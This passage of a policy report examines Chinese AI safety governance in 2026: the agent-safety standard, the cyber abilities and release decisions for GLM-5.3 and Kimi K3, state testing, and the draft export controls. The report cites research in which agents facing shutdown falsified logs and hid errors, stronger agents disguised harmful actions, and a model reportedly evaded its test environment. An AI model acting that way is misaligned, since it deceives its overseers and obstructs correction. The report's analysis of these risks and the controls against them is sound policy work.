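Many Chinese experts rely on limits of this kind when they play down the more extreme dangers. According to Geopolitechs, they think American scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. This argument is good for the furniture maker's agent but weaker for an agent that can find flaws in the systems that enforce the limits, as the models that broke out of their test environments did.

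The measures so far deal mainly with ordinary operational failures, such as an agent leaking data, following a fraudster's instructions or exceeding its permissions. The threats they list, their remedies and the proposed standard's focus on public products all reflect this. They contain nothing specific to the framework's scenario of AI that copies itself and seeks power.

The two kinds of danger are harder to separate than this suggests, however, as research involving one of the lead drafters shows. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, researchers from China Mobile and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested ten frontier models as agents, using dilemmas in which an agent could complete its task only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some agents that saw signs of an approaching shutdown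 falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the dilemmas to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not predict how often agents would misbehave in an office. But if a payments agent falsified its logs, that would be an operational failure, and the agent would also be working against the people trying to correct it.

The four abilities in the May policy are less useful against such an agent. AIR, a research system from Tianjin University, detected and repaired agents' failures more than 90% of the time in tests, but it does this by guiding the agent through the repair with its own tools. An agent that has made a mistake can help with this, but one that is hiding what it did may not. A team at Fudan University found that stronger agents tended to disguise harmful actions as legitimate ones, while weaker agents did harm through incompetence.

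To cover loss of control in the stronger sense, the mandatory standard would need to contain at least the following:

- a definition of loss of control that includes agents that evade or obstruct their operators, as well as agents that make mistakes
- a test in which a person orders the agent to stop before it has finished, while the agent has enough access to interfere with the order, and a pass mark for that test
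- a requirement to keep the off switch, the permissions and the logs in systems that the agent cannot change, and to stop any copies or other agents it has started
- tests that the agent cannot easily tell apart from real use
- a duty to withhold or withdraw an agent that fails
- coverage of agents that a developer is still testing or uses only in-house

The drafters could include the first five without going beyond their announced scope. Laboratories can test all of them to some degree, and the definition would add no burden. The sixth conflicts with a standard for public products, so even a strict version would, like the chatbot filing rules, leave a developer free to run a dangerous agent in its own laboratory.

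## GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the tests of dangerous capability in Chinese models

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

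Chinese officials could treat AI hacking as a foreign threat while only American models were good at it. Chen Yixin still named only American models in his article a month after the GLM-5.3 announcement. But the Chinese government cannot blame the United States for a Chinese model that anyone can download, and it has the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing one.

### A coding model that became good at attack

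GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose coding model, unlike Tulongfeng, a specialised system that the security company 360 claimed in June matched Mythos. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley for matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training of the shared base model. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

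Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai's model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, has a section called "Emergent Cyber Capability", though the training makes these abilities less accidental than "emergent" suggests. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the card describes them as having grown faster than expected. The company apparently wanted a model that was better at finding vulnerabilities and was surprised by how good it became at attack.

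This is awkward for regulators because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a rule based on a model's size would have treated the two alike.

Z.ai published these results, which nobody had independently verified at the launch:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find flaws in code and confirm that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turn known flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
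| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in two hours / six hours | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 |

Z.ai emphasised CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. The results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are more worrying because these test whether a model can write working attacks. Defenders can repair a flaw once they find it, but a working attack is mostly useful for breaking in, although security researchers also write attacks to show how serious a flaw is. GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5 on these tests, but it more than doubled its predecessor's scores in about two months.

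### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai gave selected partners access to the model while it held back the weights, and promised to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It said that software screens users' requests and monitors the model's work, and that it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai wanted these measures to stop attackers without blocking people who fix bugs, teach cybersecurity or test systems with permission.

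The weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring, which are separate from it. The model is still trained to refuse, but users can retrain it until it no longer does. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Z.ai keeps a little control over the model through a special licence, listed on its *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some companies that sell access to models to pass a Z.ai security review once their revenue exceeds a threshold. This could stop a large hosting company from offering GLM-5.3 without safeguards, but a criminal would ignore it. Hardware is also a barrier, since KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes.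 That rules out an ordinary laptop, but a group could still run the model on rented servers.

The delay was more useful for warning people. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai told organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. The company says its models found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as critical or high, while IlSoftware.it describes 1,097 as medium to high. The two-week delay left very little time to repair that many flaws and install the repairs on every affected machine.

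There is no public evidence that any official ordered, reviewed or approved the delay, and Reuters and Axios present it as Z.ai's own decision. The company had commercial reasons to draw attention to the danger, because it was promoting GLM-5.3 as an open alternative to Mythos, and a warning that a model is alarmingly good at hacking also advertises its abilities. Z.ai's shares still fell nearly 4% that day, and an analyst quoted by eWeek called the company's commercial position "completely unsustainable".

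Wagner saw the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open-weight models in a more sophisticated way. That is a fair description of the procedure, but the model card released with the weights listed the same cyber scores as the announcement, so Z.ai does not seem to have made the model less capable of cyberattacks before publishing it.

### British and American tests of Kimi K3

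Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. CAISI (2026) describes two tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from causing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not reach it on any.

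The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI and UK AISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if directed to and given initial access to the network. They also noted that the simulation is easier than many real networks because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

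K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. So although K3 was the weaker attacker in the laboratory, an ordinary user who wanted help with an attack might have got more from K3 than from a stronger model that refused. The claim that K3 got past the limits of a British test environment comes from Frontier Security, a private American company, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

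CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and a finding that Chinese models are weaker and less safe suits the US government. There are still good reasons to trust these results. A British institute took part, ExploitBench is public, and Z.ai's model card gives GLM-5.2 the same ExploitBench score as the two governments found. Z.ai may have copied that score from published results, but it did not dispute it. The main weakness is the small number of tests. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited what the testers could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

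### Moonshot's less dangerous successor

In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training, including the environments it used for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

Filtering a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse. Someone who downloads a model that can carry out attacks but has been trained to refuse only has to remove the refusal. If the model never learned the skill, they have to train it to do so, which takes suitable data, computing power and expertise.

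However, the filtering had only a limited effect, according to Moonshot's own figures. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. It still did better than its predecessor. General coding skill probably explains much of this, because a model that can read and repair complicated software already has many of the skills needed to break it.

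Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a promise to stay behind the world's best models. It sets no fixed limit, so the level Moonshot considers acceptable will rise whenever another company releases a model that is better at hacking.

Other Chinese companies became more careful that autumn. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba did not publish the weights of the latest model in its flagship Qwen series. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. ByteDance set up a safety department. AI Safety in China also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without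 doing the task properly.

By then, people were using open models in attacks. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October, the American security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### How far behind are the open models?

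UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks at the start of 2025, and four to seven months behind by mid-2026, according to The Decoder. The estimate covers open-weight models in general, but the leading ones are largely Chinese.

The institute found a larger gap when it looked beyond narrow cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, sees this as a sign that open models can do well on particular tests and still generalise less well than closed ones. He has an interest in the comparison because he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. K3's results partly fit his view, since it did better at individual steps of an attack than at completing one.

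CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models over time shows both improving, with the Chinese ones consistently behind. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one has about a 91% chance.

The lag matters because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. UK AISI warned that today's most advanced cyber abilities might soon be available without the safeguards of the closed models. GLM-5.3's results suggest this can happen faster than the average lag implies. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws about two months after Anthropic released that model, though it was still worse at turning them into attacks.

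### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Government testers have examined only some Chinese models, and mostly for hacking. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is broader. It tracks models from many companies and gives each one a separate risk index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

An early report from the project, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found that the highest risk index on record had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures describe only the riskiest model so far in each area, so a typical model could have become safer over the same period.

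The index evidently accounts for safeguards as well as ability, because OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low despite being among the most capable. The scores of the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then fell. Concordia AI works closely with Chinese regulators and companies, so it had some reason to be lenient with Chinese models. The results are more credible because it still rated them as riskier than American ones.

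AI Safety in China reported in May that Concordia AI had found safeguards against misuse improving in the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible explanation is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for malware or poisons and teach the model to decline them. Developers can't collect similar requests for loss of control, because it arises when a model deceives its testers or exceeds its permissions while working on a harmless task. Developers also have more reason to work on misuse, since a chatbot that gives a journalist a recipe for a weapon causes an immediate scandal.

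By August, Concordia AI was reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, if version 2.0 of the platform, launched on 19 July, uses harder tests or a different scale. But the models were also improving, as the British and American tests of K3 showed that same month.

### What Chinese state institutes test

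CAICT has published the most detailed test results of any Chinese state body. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two, according to AI Safety in China.

The detailed results were worse than "medium" suggests. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the models' outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when faced with more advanced tricks for getting round their safeguards. They resisted in only 53.7% of cases when given existing code and asked for a malicious version.

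CAICT did not link most of its results to named models, as ChinAI points out, so customers cannot avoid the two high-risk models. Its tests are voluntary, and it relies on an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part, so it has a reason not to embarrass them.

Chinese researchers found less danger when they tested models on more realistic attacks. PACEbench, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners, tested seven frontier models on networks with several machines and real defences. The models solved some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past the defences. PACEbench concluded in late 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. K3 has since completed a 32-step attack, but on a network that nobody was defending.

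CAICT's 2026 tests, scheduled for June and July, covered the security of coding models again, along with smartphones with built-in AI, the platforms companies use to develop models, and agents that automate security work. ChinAI also highlighted a test of how far AI can write code without human help. That test could become useful for tracking AI that speeds up its own development, one of the worries in version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

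The industry ministry is also building a benchmark through another of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that the institute began recruiting companies and experts in July because existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and its targets include false answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

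The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, as does the national standard for chatbots, so the institute probably adopted that standard's list. If so, the new benchmark will also have no entry for attacks like those K3 attempted. The announced dimensions do not mention biological weapons or loss of control either.

### Do officials act on the results?

Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since it allowed all three. It adds that open release may benefit China by improving foreign developers' opinion of the country.

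That conclusion assumes that officials knew what the models could do and made a decision. They may have had no test results on dangerous capabilities. Matt Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the overwhelming majority of the time companies spend on the required tests goes to political and social content, and that the approvals, which amounted to licences in 2023, have since become more like registration. A regulator could therefore have a lot of paperwork on K3 without learning that the model would help someone attack a company's network.

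Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, confirmed to the Simon Institute, a governance group, that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. According to ChinAI, she said the system mainly relies on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". That system worked about as well as it can with GLM-5.3, whose developer noticed the danger, announced it and then decided for itself how long to wait.

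In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on AI, the clearest sign that the authorities are now paying attention to dangerous capabilities. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft sets technical thresholds for abilities such as generating malicious code, escaping sandboxes and self-replication. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In early November an official at the state planning commission said China was speeding up new safety standards and intended to build security into the development of AI.

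Ding and Anderson connect the companies' new caution to this proposal. The timing supports them for Tencent, which released Hy4 in November. Moonshot's curbs are harder to explain this way, because the company announced K3.1 Pro only about a week after the draft appeared and must have filtered the training data earlier. Moonshot may have expected the proposal, since officials had discussed limits with AI companies in the summer. It may also have been responding to the criticism of K3. Z.ai's delay in August came two months before the draft.

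Sheehan thinks China could respond quickly if its leaders considered AI cyberattacks as serious a threat as political dissent. Companies already know how to run tests and submit the results, and the regulator already has staff to receive them. Officials would need to add tests for attack code and network break-ins, set a level that a model may not exceed, and make companies wait for an answer.

For now, the public learns about a Chinese model's dangerous abilities mainly from the company that made it. Z.ai published its cyber scores and described its safeguards, and Moonshot reported how much its filtering had reduced K3.1 Pro's score on a test that outsiders cannot check. It is not publicly known whether either company gave regulators more than this, or whether any Chinese official saw the results before release. Outsiders can test an open-weight model once it is released, but by then nobody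 can recall it. If more companies follow Alibaba and keep their weights private, fewer dangerous models will circulate freely, but independent testers will depend on whatever access the companies allow.

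## The 2026 export controls on Chinese AI models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of the country's most advanced AI technology. A government could want such controls to keep dangerous models from spreading or to keep valuable technology from competitors. The ministries gave safety as their reason for controlling AI, but they put AI on the same list as solar cells and gene therapies.

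### From closed meetings to a draft

Officials had been talking to AI companies about limits since June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) led closed meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the state planning agency was also involved. The options under discussion ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Cheung and Wang (2026) cite a Reuters report that officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

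In October the ministries used an older instrument, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which MOFCOM has revised regularly since 2001. They added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), recent additions have mostly covered rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance of world production gives it leverage.

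The proposal, known as Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that would need a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment, and two days later Ding and Anderson still described the list as a draft. Companies may get little warning of the final version, since a July 2025 adjustment to the catalogue took effect on the day the ministries published it.

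One duty has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register with MOFCOM to export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export began before then. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license.

### What the draft would control

For large models, the draft covers the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or making it answer faster. A company would need a licence to export any of this if the model meets one of three tests:

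- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, for training computing power, by 20 October. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the most computing power used to train one was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, exceed the second threshold, for the number of parameters. The second threshold matters because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of their network for each request. Such models take less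 computing power to train than their size suggests, so a limit on computing power alone would miss them. But developers could avoid the second threshold by keeping the number of parameters just below it.

The third test is the vaguest, since the ministries name no ranking body. None of the three tests measures whether a model can do harm, and under the third, a model could need a licence for being among the ten safest in the world. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, but the model would probably need a licence under these tests only if it reached a top-ten list, since none of the company's models had reached 2 trillion parameters by October.

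Other entries deal with harm directly. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, summarises the bans. Companies could not export AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also could not export high-performance agents for use in such systems. Exporting AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence.

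The ministries would also control some models because of their training data. A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, could not leave the country. One trained on "important data", which could endanger national security or social stability if it leaked, would need a licence. Both rules would apply even if the data itself stayed in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions to the licence requirement. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material, provided that the data did not materially improve research in the field concerned, the developer took safety measures, and the model does not reproduce the data.

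Selling a company can also count as an export. The registration duty applies when an owner transfers technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects this last case to Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new system, they could use export law against such a deal even if the company had moved to Singapore. The ministries do not list employees taking their knowledge to a foreign company as a case that requires registration, but MOFCOM can add cases by notice.

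MOFCOM explained the exceptions in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a set of answers to reporters that the technology site IT之家 reprinted. For a model that needs a licence, much depends on how foreigners would get it:

| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No licence |
| A lightweight version on a phone or computer | No licence |
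| The company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| A customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Open publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Technology already published | No licence |

MOFCOM says that automatic licences would let companies export more or less as soon as they report. It also promises extra help for members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization. But Akin points out that the government has not released all the details of these easier procedures.

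Oddly, under the fourth and fifth rows, a laboratory would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one hospital in Malaysia, but an automatic one to give them to everyone in the world.

### Safety or national assets?

MOFCOM's spokesperson said criminals or other non-state actors could use the listed technologies to attack infrastructure and government systems, and that the export controls would keep AI under human control. The English version of the remarks in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* presents the measure as a way to protect "the shared security of humanity". The ministry also said the controls were not aimed at any particular country.

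A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, sees the same list as a record of China's valuable technologies. China is at or near the front in most of them, and the commentary argues that it used to fear others cutting it off but now has something they want. It treats the controls as bargaining chips against American restrictions on semiconductors. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura similarly told The Straits Times that Beijing had picked industries where its advantage is growing.

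The drafters may not distinguish sharply between these motives. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". But the two motives would produce different rules, and several details of the draft fit asset protection better. MOFCOM promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, even though an old model that writes working malware is still useful to a criminal. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the main items on the registration form are the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. Safety test results are not among them. Export controls also would not stop a company from selling the same attack tool inside China.

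The ban on exporting AI for malicious code is the best evidence for the safety motive, since a government that only wanted to protect commercial secrets could have required a licence instead. The exemption for online access fits both motives, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can protect its secrets, watch for misuse and cut off hackers.

The automatic licence for open publication fits neither explanation. It lets a company give away a model that is both a valuable asset and a possible weapon, and it gives the state little more than a record of the release. The reason for it has to be sought in what Beijing gets from open weights.

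### What Beijing gains from open weights

The first benefit of publishing a model's weights is that it eases the shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang. A company that runs its model for customers needs enough chips to serve them all. If it publishes the weights, many users run the model on their own machines, and developers around the world improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can also use the published weights to adapt their products to the model. They need this help because, by Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

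Open models have also spread Chinese technology abroad. In 2025 people downloaded more Chinese open models than American ones for the first time, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, expects countries that use these models to also accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". This may happen with technical standards, but Singapore can use Qwen without adopting Chinese rules on political speech.

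In China, open weights let banks, ministries and the armed forces run a model offline on secret data. A closed Chinese model would also keep the data in the country and within reach of regulators, but its supplier could still cut off the service. Wanting control over technology is therefore a reason to publish the weights.

The first argument against open weights is that they can be misused, a risk the regulators' own AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledges. Gu Lingyun, a researcher at Peking University, raised the problem in May at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July that this hardly matters, because most people lack the computers to run such models on a threatening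 scale and the United States already has better ones. But a criminal group can rent servers, and Z.ai itself delayed GLM-5.3 a month after the interview.

Companies also give up income when anyone can host their models. In January, according to Chinese press reports, Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release full weights while managers cared more about selling access. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Z.ai opened its models after DeepSeek's success. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said openness made the company famous and that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's online service anyway. Publishing weights also shows rivals much of a model's design, although the training data and code can stay secret.

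### Tiered governance

"Tiered governance" (分级管理) is a proposal to keep most of these benefits while holding back the riskiest models. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, set out the clearest version at the May roundtable. The October draft resembles it, with one important difference:

| Chen's tiers | Chen's proposal | The October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | File with the regulator | Mostly free to export |
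| Strategic and frontier technology | Export controls and a security assessment | A licence, automatic for open publication |
| Core technology bearing on national security | No open release, or only within strict limits | A ban on export |

Chen wanted a security assessment in the middle tier, where most frontier models would fall. The assessment would give officials a chance to find out what a model can do before it spreads, a chance they would lose if an automatic licence required only a report.

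Another scholar, Huang Li, would define the top tier by danger. She proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help people make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the criterion about computer flaws would ban publishing the weights of nearly every good coding model, since a model that can repair software can usually find its flaws.

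The idea is only partly official. Chen and Huang give their own views, though a court hosted Chen and a major state research fund supported Huang's work. In late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the logic of tiers to a general audience. In October MOFCOM said that its exceptions reflected a "graded and classified" approach (分级分类), so the principle is now part of trade policy. China has no public scheme that sorts models into tiers for domestic release. Cheung and Wang write in their summary that Beijing "is converging on" tiered governance, but in August it was more accurate to say, as they do in their conclusion, that it was still a conversation among scholars and in party media.

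### Will the strongest models stay in China?

Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford University, warned in Tech Policy Press that August against assuming that a crackdown on open weights was inevitable. He compared such forecasts to American scholars' long wait for China to become a democracy. In his view, Xi had endorsed both open source and control, and the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

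Webster doubts that dissidents with an uncensored model would change Beijing's mind, because they would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor users. A cyberattack could, especially if the world blamed a Chinese model for a catastrophe as many blamed China for Covid. But to be dangerous, an attacker with a new model would also need skill and computing power, and China was already very exposed to capable states. A demonstration that AI can help create a pathogen might alarm leaders more, though they could respond by making developers remove dangerous material from the training data.

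He also reports that Chinese experts argue it is safer to follow the Americans. If Chinese models are about six months behind, any extraordinary danger should appear in an American lab first, and Beijing can then stop the next Chinese release. This is the weakest part of the case for patience, because the lag has been shrinking at cyber tasks and officials need time to notice a danger, agree on a response and order companies to follow it. American companies also put safeguards on their public models, so an American release may not show what people will do with a similar model that has none.

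Gradient Flow was more cautious in July. It advised businesses to stop assuming that every new model from Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek would come with downloadable weights, though it did not expect Chinese open models to disappear. It thought the first real signal would be how the large laboratories released their next models.

That signal has been mixed. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and had then published models and licensed them for use abroad (IT之家, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). The duty to register had begun six days earlier, so it had evidently not delayed them for long. Yuyuan Tantian added that AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Stan's headline goes too far, because the two companies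 had registered under a temporary procedure and the licensing system did not exist yet. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models before the announcement.

Alibaba, by contrast, withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, but its decisions are poor evidence of what the state wants because it had commercial reasons to withhold them. Earlier in the year it had kept the best Qwen 3.6 model closed, which Webster attributes to its large cloud business. It then published weights again with Qwen 3.8, while asking companies that host the model for a share of their revenue.

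Webster was right that Beijing would not simply end open release, and Cheung and Wang were right that it would sort technologies by sensitivity. The size threshold supports the expectation that the strongest models will stay in China. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion. Within a year or so, nearly every Chinese flagship model could need a licence. Officials could then keep these models in China without a new rule if they stopped granting licences automatically.

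### Publishing a model that can hack

Imagine a Beijing laboratory that has trained a coding model with 1 trillion parameters. Its own tests show that the model finds software flaws and turns many of them into working attacks. The laboratory wants to offer a chatbot in China and publish the weights on an American website. In mid-November 2026, its position would be roughly this:

| Step | What the laboratory must do |
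|---|---|
| Test the model for hacking ability | **No public rule.** It may test as much or as little as it likes |
| Show the results to officials before release | **No public rule** sets a test or a deadline |
| Launch the chatbot in China | Assess the service and file with the internet regulator; the 31 listed risks do not include help with cyberattacks |
| Decide whether the model is too dangerous to publish | **No public rule** sets a limit on hacking ability |
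| Publish the weights abroad | Register with MOFCOM first, if the model falls under one of the listed technologies |
| Wait for permission | **No public rule** makes registration depend on an official's approval |

The fifth step is difficult because the laboratory has to classify the model itself. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example of an export that companies must register, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered before they published. A cautious laboratory would do the same. But the laboratory has to state on the form who will receive the technology, and anyone with an internet connection can receive an open model. ChinaTalk suggests that a box for exports without a contract may be meant for such releases.

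The national standards administration (国家标准委, 2026) has ordered a mandatory standard on agent safety, but the standard does not yet fill any of the gaps in the table.

If the catalogue takes effect as drafted, the laboratory's model could fall under two conflicting entries. The model is too small for the 2-trillion test and probably used too little computing power for the first one. Its ability to find flaws could put it under the entry that requires a licence, and open publication would make that licence automatic, so approval could come within days. Its ability to write attacks could put it under the entry that bans export, provided it meets the technical thresholds and could be used against infrastructure or government systems. The ban would presumably prevail, since an automatic licence makes little sense for something nobody may export, but MOFCOM's answers do not address a general-purpose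 model that does both.

The laboratory could avoid the question by publishing early. MOFCOM plans to exempt technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules are final. This is most troubling for a model like this one, because the laboratory would lose weeks it could have spent warning the owners of vulnerable software.

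## The national AI law that has not been written

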